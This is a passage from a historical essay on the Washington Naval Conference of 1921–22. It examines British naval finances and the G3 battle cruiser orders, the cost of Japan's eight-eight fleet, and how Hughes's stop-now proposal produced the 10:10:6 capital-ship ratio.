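Harding may not have wanted the trade at all. He wanted the battle cruisers, and Lodge, who had just dined with him, expected the offer to fail. Harding may have seen the offer mainly as a way to get the ships built. But Hughes had publicly offered to scrap them, and Harding could hardly withdraw that offer once the other powers had accepted it.

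### What London and Tokyo made of Congress

Congress debated the naval bill in public, and even provincial newspapers in New Zealand reported the votes. On May 30, 1921, the British MP Joseph Kenworthy asked Prime Minister Lloyd George about Borah's amendment and suggested that Britain stop spending on new warships until its outcome was clear. According to Hansard, Lloyd George replied, "I have observed the proceedings in the United States Senate," and added that no invitation had yet arrived.

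British leaders followed these debates but do not seem to have concluded that the American program would collapse. In December 1920 Beatty had told the Committee of Imperial Defence that even a well-meaning Harding administration could hardly be expected to leave the ships already laid down unfinished. Beatty wanted new ships, which gave him a reason to take the American ones seriously. Winston Churchill's view is better evidence, because in August 1919 he had argued that Britain could stop building all major warships. On February 26, 1921, less than two weeks after the House voted to fund the 1916 program, he wrote that the naval position toward Japan and America was "rapidly becoming very serious." He now wanted about four new capital ships a year for four or five years.

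During the conference, the foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, still worried about what would happen if it failed. According to Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy*, his telegram to Balfour shows a fear that Britain would have to enter an arms race that it could not afford and lacked the political will to sustain. The telegram supports both readings of the treaty, since Curzon took the arms race seriously and also thought Britain was unable to sustain one.

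The British had sensible reasons not to count on Congress to refuse to pay for the ships. In 1921 Congress complained about the cost of the Navy and then paid most of it. Britain would also have fallen years behind if it had waited for the Americans to give up and they had kept building.

There is less evidence from Tokyo. Maurer describes Japanese naval planners preparing for outcomes that ranged from finishing their entire program to freezing every fleet at its existing size, depending on what the Americans decided to build. He also says that most informed observers expected any agreement to let the United States complete the 1916 ships. The Japanese plans show that the navy was prepared for a halt on both sides, but not how likely it thought Congress was to stop the American ships without an agreement.

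## British finances and the four battle cruisers ordered in October 1921

Britain covered less than a third of its war spending from taxes and other income and borrowed the rest. Gamble puts the national debt at about £650 million before the war and nearly £7,800 million by the autumn of 1919. Servicing the debt took about 14 percent of the budget before the war and two-fifths of tax revenue after it.

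About £1,027 million of the borrowing came from the United States, whose fleet the Admiralty now wanted to match. Britain had lent more abroad than it had borrowed, but £568 million of those loans had gone to Russia, and the United States could still demand repayment even though the Bolsheviks had repudiated Russia's debt to Britain.

The Navy was an obvious place to save. It had 407,317 men at the Armistice and was to have no more than 136,000 in 1920–21 (Hansard, 1920). In March 1922 the House of Commons approved up to 118,500 for the following year (Hansard, 1922).

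Spending fell too, though less smoothly. In March 1919 the Admiralty (1919) published the Navy's first postwar estimates, which came to £149.2 million. By July the First Lord, Walter Long, wanted £171 million, and the cabinet's finance committee settled on £158 million. The estimates for 1920–21 dropped to £84 million, later revised to £90 million, and those for 1921–22 were about £82 million. For 1922–23, the first year after the treaty, they were about £65 million.

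Much of the early fall resulted from the end of the war. Long attributed £75 million of the £171 million to wartime costs that would not recur.

### The Ten Year Rule and the one-power standard

On August 11, 1919, the finance committee met without anyone from the Admiralty and drew up guidelines for defense spending. The full cabinet adopted the main ones on August 15. The armed services were to assume that the Empire would "not be engaged in any great war during the next ten years," which became known as the Ten Year Rule. The cabinet also limited the Navy to £60 million a year, barred new construction, and kept the prewar standard of strength, which ministers took to exclude comparison with the American fleet.

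Naval spending never fell to £60 million in these years, but the Treasury could cite the rule against any request for ships. In a September 1919 paper, the Treasury doubted that any foreign threat was "comparable in gravity to the financial danger."

Seven months later, in March 1920, Long promised to keep a navy at least equal to any other. This one-power standard replaced the older aim of matching the next two navies combined, and it was hard to reconcile with the Ten Year Rule. In the Goldstein and Maurer volume, the historian B. J. C. McKercher treats the change as a way to save money. It was cheaper than staying ahead of the Americans, but it tied the size of the British fleet to what Congress paid for, while the Ten Year Rule based spending on how soon Britain expected to fight. Britain could follow both policies only until the new American ships neared completion.

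### The Admiralty asks for eight ships

Admiral Sir John Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland, recommended in 1919 that Britain build twelve capital ships to keep up with the United States. While touring the Empire that year, he also proposed stationing sixteen capital ships in the Pacific. He expected these to cost £14 million a year to run, nearly a quarter of the cabinet's £60 million limit.

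Admiral Sir David Beatty, who became First Sea Lord in November 1919, asked for less. In July 1920 he proposed starting four capital ships in 1921 and four more in 1922. The Admiralty's financial secretary put the cost at £84.5 million, including two aircraft carrier conversions and some smaller items. The cabinet noted only that it had made no commitment. When the Admiralty asked again in November, it warned that the navy would be inferior from 1923 to 1925 even if the ships were begun promptly.

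The supporting figures depended heavily on which ships the Admiralty counted. Its November table gave the United States 12 post-Jutland ships of more than 40,000 tons in 1924–25, Japan eight, and Britain one. In the next class down, Britain led the Americans by 13 to 11. In March 1921 the government told the Commons that in 1924 the United States would have 18 ships embodying the lessons of the war (Hansard 1921). The 1916 program contained only 16 capital ships, so the 18 must have included at least two others. *Hood* was the only British ship on either count, though.

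Lloyd George compared the decision to that of 1914 when the Committee of Imperial Defence met on December 14, 1920. He began by asking whom the Navy was supposed to fight. He ruled out Europe, which left Japan and the United States. He did not think Britain could fight the Americans, because Canada's border was indefensible and a building race might be ruinous. He also brought up the £1,000 million in American war loans.

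Beatty replied that the Admiralty could accept nine post-Jutland ships against twelve American ones and make up the difference through better design. He was also worried about the armor industry. Armstrong had closed a works near Manchester, and Vickers had contracted to supply 7,600 tons of armor plate to Japan.

Andrew Bonar Law, the leader of the House of Commons, wanted to accept some risk at sea and try diplomacy first. The committee agreed that the foreign secretary should consult Sir Auckland Geddes, the ambassador in Washington, about the chances of limiting armaments. It did not approve any ships.

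### The capital-ship inquiry

The cabinet had already decided on December 8 not to approve a building program until it had investigated whether the capital ship was still useful. The cabinet secretary, Sir Maurice Hankey, wrote in his diary that Lloyd George "wants to be able to prove that the Capital Ship is doomed."

Bonar Law chaired the inquiry. Its other members were Beatty, Long, Winston Churchill, Sir Robert Horne of the Board of Trade, and Sir Eric Geddes, the minister of transport. Eric Geddes was the ambassador's brother and had been First Lord during the war.

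The most awkward exchange for the Admiralty was about a war with the United States. The Admiralty was asking for ships to match the American fleet, but its own witness, Rear-Admiral Roger Keyes, could not explain how they would win a war against it. Keyes said he would take the fleet to Bermuda. Bonar Law asked whether it could keep the trade route to Canada open, even with as many battleships as the Americans had. Keyes conceded that it could not do so all the time. "You would lose the war and lose Canada for the time being," Bonar Law said.

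Both sides could cite Rear-Admiral Herbert Richmond, who headed the naval college at Greenwich. He accepted that capital ships were still the basis of sea power, but thought they would be useless if Britain could not also afford cruisers, flotillas and bases. He wanted research into new weapons and perhaps a smaller battleship.

The members could not agree, and their report of March 2, 1921, printed two sets of conclusions on facing pages. Bonar Law, Eric Geddes and Horne found no adequate evidence that the capital ship was obsolete, but they doubted that it was wise to build large, expensive ones at that point. Beatty wanted to start building without delay, and Churchill and Long agreed.

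Gamble sees the inquiry as evidence that the cabinet was losing faith in the battleship, and Lloyd George's attitude supports that argument. But even the members most skeptical of the Admiralty's plans would not call the battleship obsolete, so cost and timing probably mattered more to them.

### From the 1921 estimates to the contracts

Within about two weeks of the report, Lloyd George allowed the Admiralty to plan for four of its eight ships. The historian Matthew Wright writes on the website Navy General Board (unrelated to the American admirals' board) that the four were to receive £15 million in starting funds if the self-governing Dominions also contributed. All eight were estimated to cost £75 million. But Austen Chamberlain, the chancellor of the exchequer, refused when the Admiralty asked to order guns and armor, which took longest to make.

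At the Imperial Conference that summer the Dominions promised £2.2 million from their share of German reparations. Beatty went back to the cabinet on July 21, and this time it agreed. Harding had already proposed a disarmament conference.

The Commons debated the money on August 3. Leopold Amery, the Admiralty's parliamentary secretary, described the ships as part of a gradual replacement that the government had put off for as long as it safely could. He thought other countries were unlikely to offer to scrap ships they were already building. The Southland Times' *Naval Estimates* (1921) reported one critic's complaint that Lloyd George was going to Washington as "the dove of peace" while building dreadnoughts. The House approved the money.

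The design, known in the Admiralty as G3, was for a 32-knot ship of about 48,000 tons, with nine 16-inch guns and thick deck armor for fighting at long range. Although the Admiralty called the G3 a battle cruiser, according to Navypedia it had the same scale of protection as the slower battleships *Nelson* and *Rodney*, which Britain later built under the treaty. Maurer judges that the G3s would have been distinctly superior to any battleship that Japan or the United States completed at the time.

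The £75 million estimate averages a little over £9 million a ship. The battle cruisers may have cost somewhat less, since the four planned battleships were to carry larger guns. There were also docking costs. The director of naval construction had been planning ships 112 feet wide, to make room for compartments that would absorb a torpedo explosion, but the royal dockyards could not take a ship wider than 100 feet. The Admiralty's 1920 program included £400,000 to enlarge a captured German floating dock.

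Wright dates the contracts with John Brown, Swan Hunter and Fairfield to October 24 and the one with Beardmore to November 1. Navypedia dates all four to October 26. The cabinet suspended the contracts on November 18, six days after Hughes had proposed a halt to building and before any yard had laid a keel.

Suspension left the government free to resume construction. According to Hansard, a member of Parliament asked on December 16 what it had cost to abandon the ships, and Amery addressed only the possibility that the contracts would be canceled. Three days later, according to Hansard, he said the government would take no further action until it knew the result of the conference. The government canceled the ships on February 13, 1922, a week after the treaty was signed.

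### Beatty's objections to a naval holiday

Beatty accepted equality with the United States but opposed a long halt in building. Britain had stopped first, so a freeze would leave it with the fewest modern ships. He also worried that Britain could not rearm quickly after the halt if its yards and armor works had been idle for years. During the inquiry he had recommended slow, steady building, which he thought would keep the industry alive and make each ship cheaper.

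Lloyd George's government was prepared to accept the building holiday, and Beatty hurried home from Washington to change its mind. He told a former mistress that he would be more use in London "soothing Lloyd George and keeping him straight." Maurer attributes Britain's two new battleships less to this lobbying than to Japan's insistence on keeping *Mutsu*.

Beatty had a point about industry. When Britain rearmed in the 1930s it had to order armor plate from Skoda, in Czechoslovakia.

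### Whether the orders were bargaining counters

Wright argues that the cabinet never seriously intended to pay for the ships. American and Japanese construction was well advanced, and Britain needed something better to offer at Washington than old dreadnoughts it was already discarding. The government placed the contracts more than two months after the conference was confirmed, which fits this view. In a later article for Navy General Board, Wright goes further, arguing that the government formalized the orders "purely" as bargaining counters and that the Treasury had no intention of funding them. According to Navypedia, the cabinet would have stopped the program even if the other powers had refused to cut their fleets.

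Chamberlain's refusal to allow orders for guns and armor is the best evidence for this view, but he refused in the spring, and the cabinet approved the ships in July. The only cabinet minute that Wright cites in the first article is from December 1920. In the same article, Wright mentions a sharp fall in British output in the last quarter of 1921, which ministers could not have known about in July. Wright also concedes there that the decision was partly "a bet both ways," since Britain would have had to find the money if the conference had failed. This explanation is more convincing than the later claim that the orders were purely for show.

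Maurer argues nearly the opposite, that the government was resigned to building at least eight new capital ships and perhaps twelve. His note cites the Admiralty's projection for 1928, which shows what the Admiralty wanted or expected, not what the cabinet had decided. Maurer also dates the government's reluctant decision to compete to the winter of 1920–21. But the Committee of Imperial Defence approved no ships at its December meeting, and the inquiry split in March. Gamble finds that the cabinet was still unconvinced that spring.

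The cabinet made its largest commitment in the summer and autumn of 1921, when it approved four battle cruisers, got money from Parliament and signed contracts. Even then, it ordered only half of the eight ships Beatty wanted.

Amery's speech makes the bargaining-counter theory harder to accept. If the other powers were going to finish the ships they had begun, as he expected, Britain would need new ships even under a successful treaty. Maurer says that the British delegation had in mind an agreement that would allow new capital ships. Amery was asking the Commons for money and could hardly have called the ships a bluff, so the speech alone is weak evidence. But his expectation was common at the time, and in December Balfour tried to keep two of the G3s in exchange for scrapping more old ships, which he would have had little reason to do if the government had been unwilling to pay for any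 of them.

Most of the spending cuts associated with Sir Eric Geddes came too late to be relevant here, though historians sometimes cite them. Geddes was still minister of transport in August 1921, when the government made him chairman of a new committee on national expenditure. Wright's first article mistakenly names Sir Auckland Geddes as the committee's head and credits it with the Ten Year Rule, which the cabinet had adopted two years earlier.

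| Date | Battle cruisers and conference | Geddes committee |
|---|---|---|
| July 21, 1921 | Cabinet approves a start on the ships | |
| August 1921 | Commons votes the money (August 3) | Government appoints the committee |
| October 24 to November 1 | Admiralty places the contracts, by Wright's dates | |
| November 18 | Cabinet suspends the contracts | |
| December 14 | Talks continue in Washington | First report, including the Navy |
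| January 28, 1922 | | Second report |
| February 6 | Delegates sign the treaty | |
| February 10 | | Government publishes the first two reports |
| February 13 | Government cancels the ships | |
| February 21 | | Third report |

The committee recommended cutting 35,000 men from the 121,600 that the Navy wanted for 1922–23. It did not allow for any changes to the building program that might result from the Washington conference. Its cuts cannot explain why the cabinet ordered the ships or suspended them in November. Only earlier economies could have influenced those decisions, such as the 1919 spending limit and the finance committee's request in November 1920 for a plan to cut at least £100 million from a total defense budget of £255 million.

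The Geddes reports are useful for judging what might have happened if the conference had failed. The cabinet would have had to find money for the battle cruisers in the 1922–23 estimates just as the Geddes committee was calling for a much smaller Navy. The cabinet might have slowed construction or cancelled some of the ships.

Britain could probably have afforded the eight ships if its ministers had been willing to pay for them. Spread over four years, their £75 million cost was about £19 million a year, less than 2 percent of the roughly £1,100 million the Treasury expected the government to spend in 1921–22. But it was more than a fifth of the Navy's budget, and the American Congress could always authorize more ships, so ministers who had promised to match the strongest foreign navy could not tell how much that would eventually cost.

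## Japan's eight-eight fleet and what it would have cost

Japan was trying to keep pace with the same American program with a national income less than a third of Britain's. Its government had also gone further than Britain's by approving the money for a whole new fleet and starting to build it.

### From a 1907 target to sixteen funded ships

The eight-eight program began with the Imperial National Defense Policy of 1907, two years after Japan defeated Russia. The policy called for eight battleships of about 20,000 tons and eight armored cruisers of about 18,000, and treated the United States as the navy's hypothetical enemy. Japanese strategists applied that label to whichever power could bring the most force against Japan, friendly or not, so it was little indication that war was likely. In the Goldstein and Maurer volume, the historian Sadao Asada calls the United States of 1907 a "budgetary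 enemy," a convenient reason to ask for ships.

For several years the navy asked for far more than it got. In May 1910 it sent Prime Minister Katsura Taro an expansion plan costing more than 400 million yen, while Katsura was trying to cut spending. Hirano's study of that year's negotiations, *第二次桂内閣における海軍拡張計画*, describes how Katsura persuaded the navy minister to accept a much smaller commitment. Part of the new construction went into the existing program, and the cabinet promised to carry out the rest later, without naming a sum or a timetable. The Diet, Japan's parliament, authorized one battleship and four battle cruisers in 1911 and three more battleships in 1913.

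In 1915 the Diet refused to fund another four battleships, but between 1916 and 1918 the government approved four battleships and four battle cruisers, some of them in reply to the American program of August 1916. On paper Japan now had eight of each. But the newest ships, starting with the battleship *Nagato*, carried 16-inch guns and were so much stronger than those of a few years earlier that planners stopped counting the older eight. That left four battleships and four battle cruisers, most of them unbuilt. In 1920 a reluctant Diet funded eight more ships, to complete the fleet by 1927.

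| Stage in November 1921 | Ships |
|---|---|
| Complete or nearly complete | Battleships *Nagato* and *Mutsu* |
| Under construction | Battleships *Kaga* and *Tosa*; battle cruisers *Amagi* and *Akagi* |
| Some material assembled, no keel laid | Battle cruisers *Atago* and *Takao* |
| Planned only | Eight ships, the last four with 18-inch guns |

The yards expected to finish *Kaga* and *Tosa* in 1922, well ahead of the American South Dakotas, but half the program was still only planned.

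### A third of the national budget

The First World War cost Japan very little. Ono (2014), in *第1次大戦・シベリア出兵の戦費と大正期の軍事支出*, a study of Japanese war costs and military spending, puts the war's direct cost to Japan at about 178 million yen, roughly one four-hundredth of what Britain spent. Japanese exports also more than tripled between 1913 and 1919. Ono argues that the light burden of the war left Japan with enough money to plan a large fleet as soon as it ended. Japan's difficulties in 1921 therefore came mostly from the new armaments, unlike Britain's.

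Japan's naval budget rose from 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, according to The National Interest. Wartime inflation explains only part of the increase. The navy asked for about 120 million yen more for the 1921 budget than the year before. The army and navy together took about a quarter of the government's general budget in 1914 and half in 1921, when the navy's own share was about a third. Some Americans attributed the entire half to the navy, as Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922) does.

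Ono also converts the three countries' spending into dollars, which allows a comparison. The percentages below are calculated from those rounded figures.

| | National product | Naval spending | Navy's share of government spending | Navy's share of national product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1913 | $2.5 billion | $50 million | 18% | 2.0% |
| Japan, 1921 | $7.2 billion | $240 million | 33% | 3.3% |
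| Britain, 1921 | $23.1 billion | $330 million | 6% | 1.4% |
| United States, 1921 | $69.6 billion | $650 million | 13% | 0.9% |

The American figure is well above the $410 million that Congress voted in July 1921, probably because it covers money spent in the previous fiscal year. Even so, the Japanese navy took more than three times as large a share of national product as the American navy but spent well under half as much. If the United States had spent the same share as Japan, its navy would have had about $2.3 billion a year.

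Japan's wartime boom ended in 1920, and by one estimate the economy shrank by more than 8 percent in 1921. The balance of payments also worsened. The government looked to Wall Street for loans, which gave it another reason to avoid an arms race with the United States.

The Diet continued to fund the fleet anyway. In March 1921 both houses passed a budget that gave half the national revenue to armaments, without either calling for a recorded vote, according to the Auckland Star's *Japan's Big Fleet* (1921). They attached a resolution warning that public discipline was deteriorating because people were struggling to make a living. Congress, by contrast, spent months arguing over the American naval bill.

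### Two new ships every year

The plan's most expensive feature was its age limit. Costlow (2022) points out in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* that the eight battleships and eight battle cruisers all had to be less than eight years old. To keep sixteen ships under that age, a navy has to commission two new ones every year for as long as the policy lasts.

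*Nagato* entered service in 1920, so it would have become too old for the first line in 1928, a year after the sixteenth ship was due. If a capital ship took three years to build, Japan would always have needed six under construction. It had about that many under construction in 1921, when the navy was already taking up a third of the budget. The policy would therefore have required spending close to the 1921 level every year, even after the fleet was finished.

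Each replacement was also likely to cost more than the ship it replaced. The planners of 1907 had imagined battleships of 20,000 tons, and thirteen years later their successors were planning ships with 18-inch guns. Larger ships need larger docks and more fuel. The 1921–22 budget set aside 863 million yen for extraordinary naval spending up to 1927, in addition to the navy's regular costs, but this could not pay for replacements due after that year.

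The finished fleet would also have been expensive to run. Admiral Jellicoe put the cost of a British Pacific fleet with sixteen capital ships at £14 million a year, or very roughly 110 to 140 million yen. Japan would have spent less per ship because its crews were cheaper, but it would also have had to man or give up eight older capital ships from before *Nagato*. On Jellicoe's figure, operating the sixteen new ships alone would have taken more than Japan's entire naval budget of 1915.

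### Kato and Takahashi on the cost

Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, navy minister since 1915, had designed the program and won the money for it, but he had doubts before the Diet approved the last eight ships. In February 1919 he told a Diet budget subcommittee that if it came to competing with the United States, "we are simply not up to it." He later said "I am at my wit's end," complaining that national wealth had not grown as fast as naval spending and that Japan could not continue at the current pace.

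When Kato learned of the American invitation, he said that Japan could not build the fleet and that he wanted "to scrap it when given a chance." Costlow cites the remark as evidence that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made. The remark does show that Kato had lost faith in the program, but he said he was waiting for an opportunity to scrap it. He had not canceled any ships, and the yards kept building until that opportunity came.

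Kato's reasons went beyond the immediate shortage of money. According to Asada, he concluded from the First World War that armaments were useless without industry and trade to support them, and that Japan should have a peacetime force in proportion to its national strength. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, who was not related to him, concluded instead that a poorer country needed a large fleet ready beforehand, because the United States could turn its factories over to war production once fighting began. Both men thought Japan would lose a long industrial war, but they disagreed about whether more battleships would help it avoid one.

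Takahashi Korekiyo was finance minister in the cabinet that funded the fleet, and he became prime minister in November 1921 after an assassin killed his predecessor, Hara Takashi. Takahashi wanted to spend less on the armed services and more on education, railways and other public works, which he considered more productive. "We must be frugal where we can be frugal," he said. He also favored cooperation with Britain and the United States and restraint in China, so the savings suited his foreign policy. He told the Diet that the Washington Conference would allow lower military spending and leave "a little surplus for the future."

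Kato was less willing to give up the money. Koike, in *ワシントン海軍軍縮会議前後の海軍部内状況*, a study of opinion inside the navy, describes a bargain Kato made with Hara in September 1921. Hara, a civilian, wanted to run the navy ministry while Kato was in Washington. Kato agreed, on several conditions, including that Hara support the navy's budget after the conference. Koike reads this as protection against unlimited cuts.

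The accounts for the 1922 fiscal year show what Kato wanted to protect. The navy had about 104 million yen available for capital ships. It still spent 44 million on them and moved 35 million to other vessels, mostly cruisers and destroyers. It left only about 21 million unused and carried the remainder forward. The planned cost of new cruisers also roughly doubled, from 80 million yen under the eight-eight program to 171 million. Total naval spending still fell markedly, and Takei Daisuke, a navy paymaster who attended the conference, called the treaty an unexpected savior of the public finances. But a March 1922 cable headed *The Naval Holiday* reported that Kato had told a Japanese newspaper the world was wrong to expect a great financial saving.

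### What the navy was prepared to accept

Japanese naval planners considered full completion, a freeze, and two settlements in between, which would have given Japan eight battleships and either six or four battle cruisers. Maurer reports that by the eve of the conference the navy's leaders could accept any of these, even one that abandoned most of the program, as long as Japan had 70 percent of American capital-ship strength. A special committee had told Kato in late July that this ratio was an absolute requirement, but Kato ignored the committee's paper because he wanted to be free to negotiate.

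According to Koike, officers on the naval staff disagreed about whether the eight-eight fleet or the ratio mattered more. Vice-Admiral Takeshita Isamu wanted the full fleet regardless of what other countries built. Kato Kanji and many middle-ranking officers cared more about the ratio. The navy's study group officially put the ratio first, but Koike thinks it really meant that Japan should have both the completed fleet and a 70 percent ratio.

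An officer who wanted sixteen ships would have to oppose any large cut, but one who wanted 70 percent of American strength could accept a small fleet if the American fleet shrank too. By choosing the ratio, even half-heartedly, the navy had made the size of its program negotiable before Hughes spoke. Kato had also indicated that Japan might not insist on completing the eight-eight fleet. This made a treaty easier to reach, but it reduced what Japan could ask in return for giving up the eight ships it had not begun.

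### How far American building drove the program

Asada describes the eight-eight plan as an attempt to cope with American construction, and in July 1917 Kato told the cabinet that the United States was the leading hypothetical enemy "from the viewpoint of naval armaments." The dates only partly support this. The navy set its target nine years before Congress passed the 1916 program, and the Diet rejected four battleships a year before the program passed. After 1916 the navy got its money. American building had strengthened its argument, and the wartime boom had given the government the means to pay. The effects of the two are hard to separate because they came at the same time.

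The admirals planned the fleet as a real force, not as something to trade, and many of them still wanted it in 1921. By then its chief author regarded it as a burden. American planners had to take *Kaga*, *Tosa* and the two battle cruisers under way seriously, and the Diet had shown no sign of refusing to pay for them. Without a treaty, Japan would probably have finished these four ships and then settled for something like the eight-four fleet. The eight ships that existed only on paper were worth much less as bargaining chips, since Kato did not believe that Japan could build them.

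Koike considers it rational for the navy to have accepted limits before its ratio to the American fleet became much worse and the public finances broke down. This reasoning combines the leverage and exhaustion readings. It also seems to conflict with Buckley's estimate that Japan would have had nine-tenths of American capital-ship tonnage in 1928 if all three countries had finished their programs. If so, the American 1916 program alone posed little threat to a Japan that could complete its own. The navy's pessimism makes sense only if it expected to fall short of its program or expected the Americans to order more ships after the first sixteen, and Kato had reason to fear both.

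## Hughes's opening proposal and its stop-now rule

The American plan started with admirals who wanted to keep their ships. On July 27, 1921, Navy Secretary Edwin Denby asked the General Board how to measure a navy and what balance of strength among the powers would be fair. The Board had less than eight weeks, so it sent a questionnaire to 26 senior officers instead of holding hearings. Nearly all wanted equality with Britain, a fleet at least twice as strong as Japan's, and an end to the Anglo-Japanese Alliance. They also thought existing tonnage was the simplest way to measure a navy's strength.

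The Board agreed about tonnage. A heavier battleship generally had bigger guns and thicker armor, and a navy with many battleships usually had many cruisers and destroyers. The Board's plan of October 3 let each navy finish the capital ships it had begun but allowed no new keels after November 11. Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, gives the ceilings as 1,000,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan, more than the half of American strength that the Board thought safe. The agreement would not have stopped any American ship before its planned expiry at the start of 1928, about when the Navy expected to complete the 1916 program. It could be extended by six years.

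On October 11, J. Reuben Clark, a State Department adviser, reminded Hughes that the Board's plan limited navies without reducing them. The newer American capital ships in service totaled about 500,000 tons, so a million-ton fleet would have been twice as large, and Congress would have had to pay for the difference. Harding wanted a drastic offer, but under this plan the United States would have given up almost nothing and Japan could have continued building. Under pressure from Hughes and Denby, the Board lowered its figure to 809,600 tons on October 14, which was still far too high for Hughes.

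The administration then asked for a plan that canceled everything under construction. Hughes seems to have been the main force behind this idea, and Braisted credits Theodore Roosevelt Jr. and Captain William Pratt, a member of the Board, with helping develop it. The Board called the idea "fraught with probable dangerous results." In an October 26 paper, it argued that the fifteen unfinished ships had persuaded Japan to come to Washington and start settling its disputes with the United States and China. But it also supplied a scrapping plan, on condition that Britain and Japan scrap enough to leave a ratio of 10:10:5. Hughes later raised Japan's share to six.

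The Board's protest is an early version of the argument that the American ships under construction brought Japan to the conference, though it came from officers who were trying to save those ships. The cost of the eight-eight program, which Kato complained about, explains Japan's attendance at least as well. Even if the ships had brought Japan to the conference, Hughes could reasonably conclude that this was the time to trade them.

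### The speech of November 12

Hughes drafted the final plan with a few trusted advisers and kept it secret until the conference opened. A leak would have given the Navy's supporters in Congress time to defend the ships and foreign naval staffs time to prepare their own figures.

The delegates met in Memorial Continental Hall, near the White House, with members of Congress in the galleries and, according to Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020), some four hundred journalists present. After Harding's short welcome, most people expected Hughes to speak in equally general terms. He began with the peace conferences at The Hague in 1899 and 1907, which had discussed armaments and produced only resolutions. He then said that trying to regulate the competition was useless because every building program led to another, and that "there is only one adequate way out and that is to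 end it now."

Hughes proposed that no country build capital ships for at least ten years. The American, British and Japanese navies would abandon every capital ship they were building or planning, and scrap some of their older ships. Hughes first listed what the United States would give up, then named British and Japanese ships, which a host would not normally do in a speech of welcome.

The written proposal, printed with the speech in Harding and Hughes, also covered smaller warships. It allowed the United States and Britain each 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, 90,000 of submarines and 80,000 of aircraft carriers, and Japan three-fifths of those amounts. It set no limit on naval aircraft, because a government could easily adapt some commercial planes for war. Of these smaller warships, the treaty limited the total tonnage of aircraft carriers only.

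### Sixty-six ships or seventy

| | New ships to give up | Older ships to scrap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 ships, 618,000 tons | 15 ships, 227,740 tons | 30 ships, 845,740 tons |
| Britain | 4 ships, 172,000 tons | 19 ships, 411,375 tons | 23 ships, 583,375 tons |
| Japan | 7 ships, 289,100 tons | 10 ships, 159,828 tons | 17 ships, 448,928 tons |
| All three | 26 ships, 1,079,100 tons | 44 ships, 798,943 tons | 70 ships, 1,878,043 tons |

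Many accounts, including The Spectator's that November, say that Hughes proposed eliminating 66 ships. That count leaves out the four British battle cruisers on order, but the usual total of about 1.88 million tons includes them. The 66 ships alone would come to about 1.71 million tons.

The proposal also called on Japan to abandon eight more ships that it had planned but not started. The proposal gave no tonnage for these eight, and including them would bring the total to 78 ships. The Americans called the four British ships "new Hoods" and put them at 43,000 tons each, about 5,000 tons less than the G3 design.

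An American naval writer of 1922, whose article Teaching American History reprints, thought the public was most interested in the offer to destroy over half of all the capital-ship tonnage built or building. The share was 57 percent by the proposal's own figures, but more than two-fifths of the tonnage to be scrapped was old ships. Many of these were battleships from before *Dreadnought*, the British ship of 1906 that had made earlier types obsolete, and Britain had already scrapped some of the 19 on its list. The three navies would lose little fighting strength by scrapping these old ships and would save the cost of running them, so the 26 new ships mattered far more.

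### How stopping at once produced 10:10:6

In his speech, Hughes said that any agreement had to take account of existing naval strength, including "the extent of construction already effected" on unfinished ships. He argued that debating what each country needed instead would never end, because each was as free to compete as the others and could find grounds for building more.

But "existing strength" could mean several things, and the ratio depended heavily on which definition was used. The table below shows the ratio under five definitions, calculated from the tonnages in the American proposal. "Newer ships" are the completed ships that Hughes would have let each navy keep. The second row assumes that the American and Japanese ships in the proposal's scrapping list were one-third complete on average, and it gives Britain no credit because none of its four ships had been laid down.

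| What counts as strength | United States | Britain | Japan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All completed ships | 728,390 | 1,015,825 | 459,528 | 10:13.9:6.3 |
| All completed ships, plus a third of those under way | 934,390 | 1,015,825 | 555,895 | 10:10.9:5.9 |
| Newer ships only | 500,650 | 604,450 | 299,700 | 10:12.1:6.0 |
| Newer ships, plus all 26 new ships when finished | 1,118,650 | 776,450 | 588,800 | 10:6.9:5.3 |
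| The same, plus Japan's eight planned ships | 1,118,650 | 776,450 | about 919,000 | 10:6.9:8.2 |

(The last figure for Japan assumes that the eight planned ships would have been the same average size as its seven new ones.)

Britain did best when only completed ships counted, because it had a huge older fleet and had stopped building. That method also helped Japan a little. The General Board's count, limited to ships under 20 years old, gave Japan 6.8. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, reports that the Japanese delegation initially claimed 7.05, on a count that gave Britain 14.7.

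With all three programs finished, the United States would be well ahead of Britain but in a much worse position against Japan. Buckley's estimate for 1928 shows the same problem, although it puts Britain slightly ahead of the United States, presumably because it includes British ships that had not yet been ordered. When the General Board counted only ships under construction or authorized, it found Japan almost equal to the United States, at 10:9.7.

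The Americans needed a rule that gave credit for half-built ships but not for planned ones, and stopping construction at once did this. By November 1921 American yards had done a great deal of work on fifteen ships, while eight of Japan's were still only plans. The rule suited the Americans, but it was also reasonable, because a partly built ship is worth more than a planned one.

The amount of credit hardly changes the result for Japan, which gets 6.0 if the new ships count as a quarter complete and 5.8 if they count as half complete. Parity with Britain is harder to justify. Britain led by about 287,000 tons in completed ships, and the unfinished American ships make up that difference only if they count as 46 percent complete. Most were not nearly that far along. Hughes was therefore somewhat generous to his own side in asking for equality with Britain, and ministers who had already accepted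 equality in principle had little reason to argue.

The Navy had given Hughes figures less favorable to Japan than the 10:6 ratio he proposed. On October 26 Denby sent him totals of 1,074,755 tons for the United States and 568,920 for Japan, a ratio of 10:5.3. These totals included unfinished ships, and the American one looks too high. Completed American capital ships came to 728,390 tons, so the Navy must have counted at least 346,000 of the 618,000 tons under construction, or 56 percent. That is too much to represent work already done, because twelve of the fifteen ships were well under half complete. Hughes told the American ambassador in Tokyo that he had set Japan's share above the calculated figure to be fair and to make acceptance easier. But by a stricter count, the stop-now rule already gave Japan a ratio of about 10:6.

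Under the rule, unfinished American ships helped to justify equality with Britain, even though the United States was to scrap them. The tonnage of the newer ships that remained would have stood at 10:12.1:6.0 for the United States, Britain and Japan, so equality would have to wait for replacement ships. The Americans accepted this delay partly because the British ships were older on average, with weaker guns and more wear from the war.

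### What the United States had to offer

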